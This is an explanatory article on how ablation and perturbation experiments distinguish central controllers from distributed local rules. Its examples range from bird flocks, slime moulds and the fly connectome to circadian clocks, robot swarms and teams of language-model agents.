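# Ablation and perturbation tests for telling central control from distributed local rules

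## What the tests are meant to decide

Ablation and perturbation tests are experiments for finding out how control works in a system of many parts, starting with whether one part directs the others or the parts coordinate among themselves. Perturbation is any deliberate disturbance of a part, a link between parts, or an input. Ablation is the extreme case, which means removing or silencing a part or link to see what changes. Biologists use these tests on animals and cells, engineers on robots, and computer scientists on neural networks and teams of AI agents.

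Before starlings settle for the night, they wheel over the roost in a flock, and now and then the whole flock turns onto a new course within a few seconds, usually with no predator in sight. One bird may be leading the rest, or each bird may be copying those nearest to it, so that a turn can start with almost any bird and spread through the flock.

Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2013), in *Superfluid transport of information in turning flocks of starlings*, filmed twelve flocks with three cameras, reconstructed the path of every bird through one turn per flock, and ranked the birds by when they began to turn. Each turn started with a few birds close to one another, then passed from bird to bird at 10 to 20 metres per second and hardly weakened on the way. In *Emergence of collective changes in travel direction of starling flocks*, Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2014) found that the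 starters were near the long ends of the flock, where birds stray from the common heading more often than elsewhere. These results fit local copying but do not rule out central control, because some bird has to turn first in either case, and one turn per flock cannot show whether the same bird always starts.

Homing pigeons also turn together, and there the evidence points towards leaders. Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, put GPS loggers on flocks of up to ten birds and looked, pair by pair, for the time lag at which one bird's changes of direction best matched the other's. In 63% of the comparisons one bird clearly copied the other, typically about a third of a second later. Only 3 of 15 flights contained a loop, in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A; the rest gave a clean ranking. *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of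 homing pigeons*, *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011)

, raises an objection: the commonest lag between two pigeons was zero, so many pairs looked mutual and a strict hierarchy may not explain everything. (A zero lag would also fit two birds reacting at once to a third.)

A *central controller* is a part, or small set of parts, that gathers information from the rest and sets what they do, like the dispatcher in a taxi office. The leading pigeon meets only half of this definition, because it influences where the others go but the time lags do not show that it gathers information from them. A part following a *local rule* responds to its own state and what it senses nearby, without instructions from a controller. In *distributed control*, the behaviour of the whole arises from many parts following local rules. Resnick's *Beyond the Centralized Mindset*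 gives a simple example, a simulation of 1,000 termites among 2,000 scattered wood chips. A termite picks up a chip when it bumps into one, and puts it down when it bumps into another. After 20,000 steps the chips lay in 34 piles, though no termite had a plan for where the piles should go.

In *fragmentation*, one coordinated behaviour splits into several that no longer fit together. In *Group cohesion in foraging meerkats*, researchers walked on opposite sides of a foraging group and played recorded meerkat calls from loudspeakers. The groups stretched out and split in two more often. This was a perturbation without ablation, since the researchers removed no animals. *Intercellular communication in the multicellular stage* gives a small example of ablation. The experimenters cut the front tip off a slime mould slug, a mass of amoebae that behaves as one body, and used the time the tip took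 to grow back to compare theories of how the cells communicate.

In a removal test, taking the leader out of a led flock should make the flock lose its course or split, unless another bird is ready to take over, but removing any one bird from a flock whose birds copy one another should change little. *A critical-like collective state leads to long-range cell communication* adds an argument about milder disturbances. Orderly behaviour looks the same under both arrangements, but if each cell follows only a leader, one cell's chance deviations should not affect its neighbours, whereas cells that follow their neighbours should deviate together. Followers that attend both to a leader and to one another would make this difference less clear, and according to the paper, the two arrangements can coexist.

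### Three questions that need separate answers

Asking who is in charge tends to run three things together:

- Is there a controller?
- How strongly do the parts depend on one another? This is *integration*: the degree to which what one part does depends on the others, whether or not any part is in charge.
- Does the whole *decide as a unit*, producing one coherent choice that responds to information held by different parts?

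A starling flock seems able to decide as a unit without a controller. A few birds at one end change course, and the whole flock ends up on the new heading. How well this works depends on the local rule each bird follows in responding to its neighbours. In the usual models of flocking, where each bird simply aligns with its neighbours, a turn takes four times as long to travel twice as far, and the signal fades as it goes. In measurements of real flocks, travelling twice as far took only about twice as long. Attanasi and colleagues argue that slower or weaker transmission would stretch the flock and eventually break it up.

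If someone fires a gun near a flock sitting in a tree, every bird takes off at once because they all heard the same bang. Hardly any information passes between the birds, as both starling papers point out. An observer who judged by unison alone would mistake this for very tight coordination.

Traffic can show integration without what would usually be called a decision. Two high-school students working with Resnick programmed cars to slow down when another car was close ahead and otherwise to speed up to the limit. Jams formed without any accident or obstacle, and drifted backwards while the cars in them drove forwards. Each car's speed depended on the car in front, but the jam did not select between options.

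A controller does not guarantee a coherent choice. A dispatcher who sends two taxis to one passenger and none to the next controls the fleet, but the fleet does not act as one. On one of the four group homing flights, two of the pigeons broke away soon after release. Nagy and colleagues mention this only in a note to a table, so it is weak evidence, but it shows that a species with a measurable ranking can still lose members of a flock on the way.

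Control, integration and decisions made as a unit need different tests. Removing a suspected leader provides evidence about control. Disturbing one part and watching the others measures integration. To test whether the parts decide as a unit, an experimenter can give them different information and check whether they produce a single choice that reflects it. Philosophical theories of group agency usually require more than such a choice.

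### Degrees, behaviours and scales

Control need not be all or nothing. *Compromise or choose*, a study of vulturine guineafowl, distinguishes despotic decisions, which one individual makes, from partially shared ones, to which some contribute more than others, and fully shared ones, in which all have equal influence. Ghosh, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-production cost limits hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks*, put a number on the range between the extremes. In their simulation, a bird that has drifted too far off course turns back towards home, and each of the others then does the same with a probability that depends on the first bird's rank $i$:

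$$P_i = e^{-\eta(i-1)}$$

The top bird's influence, $P_1$, is always 1. If the hierarchy index $\eta$ is 0, every bird has the same influence; as $\eta$ grows without limit, only the top bird has any. At $\eta = 0.7$, each bird has about half the influence of the one ranked above it. When all birds had equal influence, the simulated flocks kept closer to the homeward direction than real ones do, so the model needed some hierarchy to match the GPS tracks. It needed less for flocks of four than for pairs, and less still for flocks of eight. Time lags between the real birds showed a similar trend.

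Results from eight pigeons may not apply to a flock of starlings, and the index measures inequality rather than locality. In the model, each correction can reach every other bird at once, whatever the value of $\eta$, so a flock with an index of zero would be egalitarian but would not be following local rules in the sense used here.

The answer can also depend on the behaviour. In *Disentangling influence over group speed and direction reveals multiple patterns of influence*, Averly, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tracked five groups of meerkats. They scored each animal on how strongly the group tended to turn the way the animal had been moving, and on how strongly the group tended to speed up after the animal had moved ahead faster than the group. The two scores were loosely correlated. The dominant female had the highest score for turning in four of the five groups. Animals that spent more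 time at the front had more influence over direction, but time at the front had no detectable effect on influence over speed.

*Is Leadership a Reliable Concept in Animals?* (Bourjade, Thierry and colleagues, 2015) compared three common signs of leadership in two families of Przewalski horses: leaving first, walking in front and getting others to join. In the larger family, one mare made 39% of the first departures. Observers could pick out a single front animal in only 11 movements, and a different mare was in front in 45% of those, more than any other horse. The others joined about as quickly whichever horse had left first. The researchers found no overall leader in either family, yet the horses travelled together.

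These field studies were all observational, so an animal that anticipates where its group is going will score as influential even if no others follow it. This is a good reason to run perturbation tests as well.

Whether control looks central or distributed also depends on what counts as a part. Control of a starling flock looks distributed if the parts are birds, but within each bird a brain steers the wings. A brittle star, a brainless relative of the starfish, can be counted as one animal or as five linked arms. Nagy and colleagues point to zebra herds as an example of hierarchy at several levels, so a group can have leaders within its subgroups and another ordering between them. These levels are easy to confuse. When Resnick showed the traffic program to two computer scientists, one suggested that jams moving backwards into oncoming cars might explain the accidents on Los Angeles freeways.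 The other objected that cars crash into cars, not into jams, and it took them half an hour to sort this out.

### Why people expect a leader

Resnick used the term "centralized mindset" for the habit of assuming central control where there may be none. Most of the roughly one dozen high-school students in his project at first explained patterns "by lead or by seed", meaning that either somebody had organised the pattern or something already in the surroundings had set it off. One student, asked how ants come to pile up their dead, proposed that a leader ant tells the others where to put them. Resnick thinks people have this habit because they see many things that do have a planner, such as rows of corn or a ballet, grow up in families and classrooms with someone in charge, and experience their own minds as a single actor. This is plausible, but about a dozen students who volunteered for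 a computing project are weak evidence for a claim about people in general.

His main example from science is the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which lives as separate amoebae while there is food. When the food runs out, acrasin, a chemical the cells release (cyclic AMP in this species), draws them together at scattered centres, where they form a many-celled body. According to Longino (2020), in *Interaction*, the prevailing view was that genetically distinct "pacemaker" cells released the chemical and so triggered the movement.

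Keller and Segel (1970), in *Initiation of Slime Mold Aggregation Viewed as an Instability*, started instead from identical cells spread evenly over a surface. Suppose that chance brings a few cells closer together. They raise the level of acrasin there, which attracts more cells, which release more acrasin. Random wandering and the breakdown of acrasin work against the build-up. The cluster grows if

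$$\frac{D_1 f}{D_2 k} + \frac{a_0 f'}{k} > 1$$

Here $D_1$ is the strength of the cells' response to a difference in acrasin, $f$ the rate at which each cell produces it, $D_2$ the vigour of random movement and $k$ the effective rate of breakdown. In the second term, which covers feedback, $a_0$ is the density of cells and $f'$ is the extra production that a rise in acrasin causes. Every cell has the same role in the inequality. Once sensitivity and production rise far enough, an even spread of cells becomes unstable and any chance clump can start aggregation. Another group had just measured hundredfold rises in both around the time aggregation begins.

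Evelyn Fox Keller wrote about the reception of this work in her 1982 essay "The Force of the 'Pacemaker' Concept in Theories of Aggregation in Cellular Slime Mold". Other researchers went on assuming pacemakers for about a decade, and Keller took their enthusiasm as a sign that the question was "in some sense foreclosed" (quoted in Resnick). But the 1970 paper had shown only that aggregation could begin without special cells. Keller and Segel expressly left open whether such cells played a part anyway.

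Later work on *Dictyostelium* kept a role for pacemakers. *Pacemakers in aggregation fields of Dictyostelium discoideum* (1988) worked out the conditions under which a single cell could send out periodic signals. *Predicting the Distribution of Spiral Waves from Cell Properties* describes two signalling patterns, rings that spread from a central pacemaker element and self-sustaining spirals. In the model in Vidal-Henriquez and Gholami's *Spontaneous center formation in Dictyostelium discoideum* (2019), cells that differ from one another spontaneously form signalling centres wherever they are more crowded. So there can be a pacemaker, in the sense of a place from which waves spread, without a separate class of cells predetermined to act as one.

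An experimenter can also miss a leader that exists. In the pigeons, birds nearer the front tended to rank higher in the hierarchy (a correlation of 0.86 among nine birds), although Resnick wrote that the bird at the front of a flock is not a leader "in any meaningful sense" and just happens to end up there. The leader may still owe its position to local rules. *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons* found in simulations that a difference in speed was enough to make one bird lead. If speed determines which bird leads, removing the leader should leave the next-fastest bird in front. The flock would fly on, and an experimenter who looked only for a collapse would conclude that it had never had a leader.

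## Reviewing the architecture before removing anything

An experimenter who knew beforehand how a pigeon comes to lead would not make that mistake. An *architectural review* can supply knowledge of this kind. It means reading a system's wiring, code or message routes to find where control could lie. For a taxi office, it might go like this:

1. List the parts: the drivers, the dispatcher and the person who answers the telephone.
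2. Draw an arrow for every route by which one part can send information to another, and note what the sender can do with it. A dispatcher who can cancel a driver's job has more power than one who can only suggest jobs.
3. Mark where many arrows come in and where many go out. A central controller needs both. The telephone operator takes every call but passes them all to one person.
4. Note what the parts share, such as a board of bookings (memory), a rule book (instructions) or the final whistle of a football match (input). Twenty taxis may turn up at the stadium without any orders.
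5. Name the candidate controllers, including "none", and write down what each would predict. If the dispatcher is in control, taxis should stand idle when the radio fails. If the drivers follow their own rules, they should carry on looking for passengers.

The predictions need to come before the experiment, because it is easy to explain almost any result afterwards.

*A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) gives a longer checklist for software: which agents have authority, which way information flows, how agents get their roles and tasks, how timescales differ between layers, and which agents can communicate with each other. Timescales are easy to leave off a diagram. A part that sets goals once an hour sends few messages, but it may constrain everything the other parts do in between.

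### The wiring of a fruit fly

Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, did something similar for an animal. A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses that connect them. Theirs covers about 160,000 neurons in the brain and ventral nerve cord (the counterpart of a spinal cord) of one adult female fly. They cut the tissue into 7,010 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced the cells with software. Then 155 people spent about three and a half years correcting the tracing. Earlier maps covered the brain and the cord separately, which split the neurons that run through the neck.

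Those neurons matter for an old dispute about central control. In the classical theory, the senses send information to a central executive in the brain, which selects an action and sends commands down to the cord. In the ecological theory, there is no executive, and sensing connects directly to action without internal representations. Theories of embodied cognition allow some memory and representation but attribute most control to many loops between sensing and action, close to the body. They borrow from a robot design called subsumption architecture, in which each module handles one behaviour. Higher modules can recruit or suppress lower ones, but many behaviours do not need the higher modules.

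To compare the theories with the wiring, Bates and colleagues needed a measure of how strongly any neuron might affect any other, including through intermediaries. They first gave each connection a weight:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{N_i}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ onto neuron $i$, and $N_i$ is the number of synapses onto neuron $i$ from all sources. They ignored connections of fewer than five synapses. They then simulated a steady signal $s$ entering one or more source neurons, and worked out the activity $r_\infty$ at which every neuron in the network would settle:

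$$r_\infty = (I - W)^{-1}s = s + Ws + W^2s + W^3s + \dots$$

$W$ is the table of all the weights and $I$ is the identity matrix. $Ws$ is the signal that arrives in one step, $W^2s$ is the signal that arrives in two, and so on, so the sum covers every route. Suppose neuron A supplies half of B's input, and B supplies a fifth of C's. Through B, A then supplies 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of C's input. If A also supplies 5% of C's input directly, the total is 0.15. The real calculation also scales the weights so that signals going round in loops die away. Because the signal shrinks roughly exponentially with each step, the researchers took the logarithm, then added 24 to avoid negative numbers. This score, called "adjusted influence", is high when two neurons are connected by a few strong steps and low when they are connected by many weak ones.

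The team applied it to what they call effector neurons, which drive muscles, glands and internal organs. For almost every body part, the sensors that most influenced its effector neurons were in that same part. For example, sensors in the pharynx, which respond when it moves, influence its motor neurons most strongly. Sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, have a weaker influence that might stop the fly eating when the crop fills too fast.

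The neck is a bottleneck, but a wide one with many parallel lines. It contains 1,316 descending neurons, more than the 1,031 effector neurons in the analysis, and 1,849 ascending neurons. A small number of descending neurons could be enough if the brain only sent down instructions such as "walk" or "turn left". Descending and ascending neurons both lie on many of the shortest paths from sensors to effectors. Most of these neurons can influence several body parts, and the researchers could link many groups of them to a behaviour such as walking, feeding or escape.

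Other researchers have proposed two brain regions as the fly's executive: the central complex, which handles navigation, and the mushroom body, which learns associations with smells. Bates and colleagues divided the nervous system into 13 networks by how its neurons connect. Ten had above-median influence on at least one group of effectors. The central complex network and the olfactory networks, which include most of the mushroom body, did not. The two regions strongly influence only a small number of the neurons running through the neck, mainly ones for walking and steering. The team concludes that these regions supervise only some actions.

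The low influence scores are weaker support for this than they may seem. The score falls with every step, so a controller that acts through several intermediaries would score lower than a subordinate closer to the output. It is stronger evidence that the central complex and olfactory networks receive little input from the other networks, since a central controller has to gather information, and that their outputs reach only some behaviours. Bates and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which disrupting these regions had limited, specific effects, but that evidence comes from intervention, not wiring.

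They warn that their scores "do not demonstrate functional connections" and cannot replace experiments. One reason is that the score counts inhibition and excitation alike, so a neuron that stops a leg from extending can score the same as one that extends it. The map also has gaps, because the team could identify the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the synapses. Researchers already knew something about the function of 9.3% of the neurons running through the neck, and the team inferred the roles of the rest. The grouping method placed three well-known types of escape neuron with taste and touch, and the team had to move them by hand. Finally, the map comes from a single, somewhat unusual fly, which the team chose partly because it turned right 70% of the time in a maze.

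### Orchestrators and peers

Software is easier to review because you can read the code and instructions. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of teams of AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task over many steps. In one, an agent called the *orchestrator* planned the work, assigned it to nine worker agents and combined their results. In the other, ten agents with no assigned roles shared a forum.

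| What to record | Team with an orchestrator | Team with a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator | Any agent can post and read |
| Where information converges | The orchestrator | The forum |
| Where commands fan out | The orchestrator | Nowhere, by design |
| What all agents share | Model, task, tools, scoring program | The same, plus the forum and advice on using it |
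| Candidate controllers | The orchestrator | None, or an agent that takes charge |
| Prediction if the candidate goes silent | Workers finish their current jobs and wait | The others carry on |

The forum gathers information but does not choose anything, so it is a shared memory and not a controller. Other shared memories do carry orders, as in the "blackboard" systems Moore describes, where higher-level modules post plans and lower-level agents follow them. A reviewer should therefore note which components can write to a shared memory and which have to obey what is there.

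The orchestrated teams scored lower than the forum teams on all three tasks where the researchers compared them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to workers waiting for the orchestrator and sharing findings only through it. This explanation fits the diagram, but swapping a forum for an orchestrator changes the roles and instructions as well as the links. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) raises this objection to comparisons of whole frameworks. Its experiment kept the roles, prompts, tools and models the same and varied a single authority link between a manager and its workers.

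Many systems lie between these extremes. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, treat central and decentralised control as the ends of one range, with a setting $d$ that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a controller makes a plan, picks workers and reviews their results. At 1, whichever agent holds a task decides whether to do it, split it or forward it to another agent. In between, a coordinator breaks up the request and sends each piece to the decentralised group with probability $q$:

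$$q(d) = \begin{cases} 2d & \text{for } 0 < d \le 0.5 \text{ (small pieces)} \\ 2d - 1 & \text{for } 0.5 < d < 1 \text{ (larger pieces)} \end{cases}$$

Small changes in $d$ can change the architecture abruptly. At $d = 0.5$, every piece goes to the decentralised group, but at 0.5001 almost none do, though the pieces are larger. At 0.9999, nearly everything goes to that group, but the coordinator still divides the request and combines the answers. It passes the request on whole only when $d$ is exactly 1. Moving from 0.9999 to 1 cut accuracy from 29.5% to 4.2% on one set of problems and raised it from 88.7% to 95.3% on another.

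An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of six cases. As Peng and colleagues point out, this does not show that mixing the two kinds of control helps. One of the most accurate settings used only the decentralised group and another was almost entirely centralised, so the benefit may have come from breaking up the task.

A reviewer also has to read what the agents have stored. In the same study, the decentralised agents kept records of past work and used them to decide where to send new tasks. The researchers compared how the central and decentralised groups spread work among five types of agent, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was about 0.58 when the records came from a different kind of problem and about 0.015 when they came from the same kind, although the code had not changed.

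### What the diagram leaves out

A hierarchy can arise without anyone designing it. Wang and colleagues searched 707 forum runs for leaders and found five in which one agent gave most of the instructions throughout. All five involved small teams on the same task, locating a source of groundwater pollution. In the one run they read in full, nothing in the team's design distinguished agent 2 from the others, but it began dividing up the search eight minutes after agent 4 found a promising area. Over the next five hours, agent 2 assigned steps by name, settled a disagreement and declared some directions closed to everyone. It wrote 31 of the team's 56 instructions to named agents. When it told agent 4 to hold, agent 4's submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes.

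Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, also reports hierarchies forming spontaneously among language-model agents that chose their own roles. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, measured hierarchy in three simulated agents that learned to push a box together with no central controller. For each pair, they calculated how much one agent's action would change if the other's state changed slightly, then added up the results to rank the agents. The ranking changed as the team went from pushing straight ahead to avoiding an obstacle or turning the box. It also depended on the starting values of the agents' neural networks, with one agent leading throughout in some teams and the lead alternating in others. A diagram of the links between agents would be the same for all these teams. But the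 calculation measures integration, and an agent may affect what the others do simply by being in their way.

A diagram can also contain links that carry no influence. Reading the forum was voluntary, so an arrow between two agents meant only that one could learn from the other. Even a message that arrives may have no effect. The 2026 study *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* found that an agent may see a convention used by another family of models without adopting it. Logs can help identify which links were used. For example, Wang and colleagues could check that agent 4 had opened the order to hold before slowing down.

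Control may also come from people outside the diagram, like the human operators behind some agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### Copies that agree without messages

Agents can act alike with no links between them if they run on the same model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model, which is a particular set of trained weights, from an instance, which is the model together with the text it is currently working from. The same training shaped the answers of every instance of a model.

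If a model gives answer $k$ with probability $p_k$, two independent copies with the same prompt will agree with probability

$$\sum_k p_k^2$$

Suppose a model prompted to name a city outputs Paris 70% of the time and Tokyo 30%. The outputs of two copies will match 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). If a model always outputs the same city, its output will always match its copy's.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put 12 such questions to 16 models and 301 people. With no reason to match, copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time on average, and pairs of people did so 14% of the time. When matching would earn a reward, agreement rose to 72% for the models and 31% for people. Part of the rise came from focal points, options that stand out enough for agents to converge on them without communicating. When asked for any positive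 number, the models answered 1 in 5.8% of cases, but this rose to 78.8% when they had to match another model.

The same similarity hurts agents when they need to differ. When rewarded for giving different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in games where two copies had to choose different actions without communicating. Several small models did almost as badly as possible, though two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better.

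A shared model is a common cause of its copies' behavior, like a gunshot that sends every starling into the air, so agreement between copies does not show that they decide as a unit. The model is not a central controller in the sense used here, because it does not gather information from the copies while they work. A reviewer should record the model, version and prompt behind each agent and treat them as shared inputs. Using different models reduces the problem but may not remove it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong, and more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

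If this common cause explains the copies' agreement, cutting the messages between them should leave much of it intact, and changing the model behind one of them should reduce it. Ballestero and colleagues tested the second prediction by pairing different models, and agreement fell whether the models were rewarded for matching, for differing or for neither.

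## Designing a removal test

After writing down the candidates and their predictions, the experimenter can choose what to remove, how to remove it and what to compare the result with. The body's clocks are a useful running example because biologists have tried nearly every kind of removal on them. Almost every cell of a mammal contains a molecular clock, a loop of genes and proteins that cycles about every 24 hours. The suspected controller is the suprachiasmatic nucleus, or SCN, a pair of tiny clusters of neurons just above where the optic nerves cross. It receives signals about light from the eyes, and destroying it abolishes an animal's daily rhythm of activity and rest. *Hierarchy or Heterarchy of Mammalian Circadian Timekeepers?* (Bechtel, 2024) recounts how researchers first took the SCN for the body's only clock and later found the others.

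### What to remove

Removing a whole part is the most direct way to test whether a behaviour needs it, but it also removes everything else the part does and all its links to other parts.

Cutting a single link is more specific. In *Suprachiasmatic Nucleus Interaction with the Arcuate Nucleus; Essential for Organizing Physiological Rhythms*, researchers cut the connections between the SCN and the arcuate nucleus, a nearby region that handles signals about hunger and fat. The activity of a clock gene in the SCN kept rising and falling as strongly as in animals that had surgery without the cut. But according to Bechtel, animals with this cut lose their daily rhythm of movement in constant darkness, though they keep it under a regular light schedule. So a working clock in the SCN is not enough to maintain this rhythm in constant darkness, and the SCN also has to exchange signals with other regions.

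The experimenter can also leave the link alone and block one kind of message. Glucocorticoids, hormones from the adrenal glands, can reset the liver's clock. When researchers inactivated the liver's receptors for them, an injected glucocorticoid no longer reset the clock, but the liver still kept time with the SCN, so other signals must carry the time as well. In a roughly opposite experiment that Bechtel also describes, researchers put a transplanted SCN inside a membrane that let chemicals out but stopped nerve fibres from growing through. The animals' rhythm of activity came back, though some other bodily rhythms did not.

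Some messages travel outside the system. The SCN influences when a mouse eats, and meals influence the liver. Hunter and Bechtold (2025), in *The metabolic significance of peripheral tissue clocks*, describe an experiment in which researchers fed normal mice on a schedule with no daily rhythm. The mice still moved about on a daily rhythm and the clock genes still cycled, but 70% of the liver genes that usually cycle stopped doing so. Cutting every nerve from the SCN to the liver would have left this route open.

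The last thing to remove is the input, which is whatever the parts sense from their surroundings. Removing it shows whether the parts act alike only because they are reacting to the same thing, like starlings that hear a gunshot. *bmal1 driven tissue clocks respond independently to light* (2019) reports on mice in which *Bmal1*, an essential clock gene, worked in only one tissue. Light kept that tissue's clock on time without help from clocks in other tissues, and the rhythm disappeared in constant darkness. If several tissues can each follow light this way, they will keep time together under a daily light cycle even with no link between them.

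### How to remove it, how much and for how long

Deletion is simple but permanent, so the experimenter cannot put the part back to see whether the behaviour returns. Reversible silencing allows this, and an animal can then serve as its own comparison. Kornmann, Schaad and colleagues (2007), in *System-Driven and Oscillator-Dependent Circadian Transcription in Mice*, engineered mice in which the drug doxycycline controlled whether the liver's clock could run. To find out which of the liver's rhythms came from its own clock and which from signals elsewhere in the body, they silenced the follower (the liver's clock) and left the suspected controller alone. Most of the rhythms in liver genes weakened when the clock stopped, but about 10% of the genes kept cycling.

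A gentler option is to keep the part and change its output. With robots, an experimenter can replace one robot's messages with random ones while its motors and radio keep working. Random messages should do at least as much harm as no messages if the other robots depend on the content, and less if they only need to receive something now and then.

A removal test can also hold a component's output constant instead of deleting the component. Deleting *Bmal1* throughout the body stops the circadian clock. But Hunter and Bechtold describe mice that kept the gene and lost only the stretches of DNA that make its activity rise and fall each day. The other clock genes in their tissues still cycled, and so did their behaviour. The clock therefore needs *Bmal1* but does not need the gene's activity to cycle, which deletion alone would not have shown.

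The remaining option, a working substitute with a different goal, provides the strongest evidence, as the hamster transplants below show.

Starting with small removals is sensible, because a large enough one will wreck any system. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found that simulated robot swarms coped with individual failures unless too few working robots remained for the job, or other robots depended on the one that failed. Only dependence on a particular robot is evidence about control, so the experimenter should leave enough robots to do the work. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026), simulated drones formed a picture, each claiming a position in it, and the researchers then destroyed 10% to 75% of them at random. The swarm restored 90% of the most important positions in 96% of runs after losing half its drones, and in 71% of runs after losing three quarters.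 Testing only the 75% loss would have made the swarm look much more fragile than it was.

How long a part is removed matters because the remaining parts store information about it. The surviving drones received no message about the losses. Each one stopped receiving the lost drones' claims, waited for those claims to fade, and only then moved into a more important position. If an experimenter had silenced some drones for less time than a claim takes to fade, the rest would have stayed in place, and the result would have revealed nothing about how they repair the picture. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) points out that swarm researchers usually study permanent faults, which leaves open how a swarm handles a robot that repeatedly drops out and returns.

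### Comparison removals

A *comparison removal* means removing a part of equal size that is not suspected of control, or going through the procedure without removing anything. Without one, the experimenter cannot tell the effects of losing the suspected controller from the effects of surgery or of having one part fewer.

In *Circadian regulation of the PERIOD 2::LUCIFERASE bioluminescence rhythm*, researchers destroyed the SCN in six mice and gave twelve others a sham operation, in which nothing is removed. Only the mice without an SCN lost their activity rhythm, so the surgery itself was not the cause. Tissue from the back of the eye had the same rhythm in both groups, which suggests that its clock runs without the SCN. The fact that the rhythms also matched in time of day is weaker evidence, because all the mice had just spent ten days in a normal light cycle, and the light may have set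 the eye's clock directly.

Comparing two removals of the same size is not always fair. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási removed nodes from two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, all nodes had roughly the same number of links, and it made little difference which nodes were removed. In the second, most nodes had few links and a handful had very many. Removing a random 5% of the second network's nodes left the average length of the shortest route between the remaining nodes unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it.

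Neither network had a controller, or any behaviour to control. A collapse after removing a well-connected part is therefore evidence that the part was a hub, and a hub may just pass messages along, like the telephone operator in the taxi office. A better test would compare removing the suspected controller with removing another part that has about as many links. If the group copes without the other part but collapses without the suspected controller, the number of links alone does not explain the difference.

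It also helps to know which parts the test did not remove. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), researchers disabled several robots to see whether a trained swarm depended on a fixed set of individuals. The rest still passed through a narrow corridor in a workable formation. This is good evidence that the swarm could do without the disabled robots, but it may have needed one of those left running.

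### What to measure

The experimenter needs to measure the system before the removal, straight after it, and then repeatedly until the system settles. In *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a hundred simulated agents arranged themselves in a square grid, and the researcher removed 30 of them at random after 30 seconds. Two measures of error in the grid jumped at once and soon fell back below their thresholds. Recovery time runs from the removal until the measure returns to within its threshold and stays there. The experimenter should fix the threshold in advance to avoid picking one that makes the recovery look quick.

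The measure also has to capture the behaviour in question. In the drone study, counting the drones still in position after half the swarm was gone would have missed a difference between methods. With some methods, the survivors kept their positions, so the picture was reduced to the parts they already held, and they filled about half of the important positions. The method that let drones move up filled 96%.

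Recovery time alone does not show whether a system has a central controller. The drones took a median of 186 time steps to repair the picture after losing half the swarm, and a rival method, in which drones bid for positions, took 128. Neither method relied on a central controller, so a slow recovery is not in itself a sign of one. A quick recovery does not rule one out either. *SWARM+* (2026) describes a system of 110 software agents that shared out computing jobs, with two coordinators for each group. The average time to assign a job was 0.81 seconds whether or not a coordinator had failed. Assignment records can reveal a disturbance that hardly affects the average speed. In the failure tests, the system logged at least twice as many assignments as jobs, because agents had to pick up work that others had dropped.

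Fragmentation needs a number too. *Declarative vs Rule-based Control for Flocking Dynamics* (2017) draws a link between any two agents close enough to interact, then counts the separate groups. *Optimal flock formation induced by agent heterogeneity* (2025) turns such a count into a scale from 0 to 1. For $N$ agents in $c$ groups, its measure of connectivity comes to

$$K = \frac{N - c}{N - 1}$$

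If all the agents are in one group, $K$ is 1, and if every agent is alone, it is 0. But ten robots in two groups score 8/9, or 0.89, which sounds reassuring even if five have gone left and five right. *Survivable Networks via UAV Swarms Guided by Decentralized Real-Time Evolutionary Computation* (2019) raises the same problem: two groups could be a 50–50 split or a 95–5 split. One remedy is to work out the chance that two random picks land in the same group,

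$$A = \sum_k s_k^2$$

where $s_k$ is the share of agents in group $k$. This is the same sum that gave the chance of two copies of a model agreeing. It gives 0.5 for the even split and 0.905 for the uneven one.

The groups can be defined by position or by choice, depending on the question, since robots that stay close together may still disagree about where to go. The experimenter has to report the number of groups as well as the agreement within each one, because two flocks flying in opposite directions may each be in perfect agreement.

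Averaged measurements can make parts that have fallen out of sync look as if they have stopped. Earlier studies had found that daily rhythms in other organs faded after researchers destroyed the SCN, which suggested that the SCN was driving them. In *PERIOD2::LUCIFERASE real-time reporting of circadian dynamics reveals persistent circadian oscillations*, Yoo, Yamazaki and colleagues (2004) attached a firefly enzyme to a clock protein in mice, so that each tissue glowed in time with its own clock. They destroyed the SCN in some of the mice, kept them in darkness for weeks to let any lingering influence fade, and then put pieces of their organs in dishes. The organs were still keeping time, but they had drifted apart, both within each mouse and between mice. Averaging such clocks gives something close to a flat line. As Yoo and colleagues point out, studies that sampled different animals at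 different hours could easily have mistaken lost synchrony for lost rhythm.

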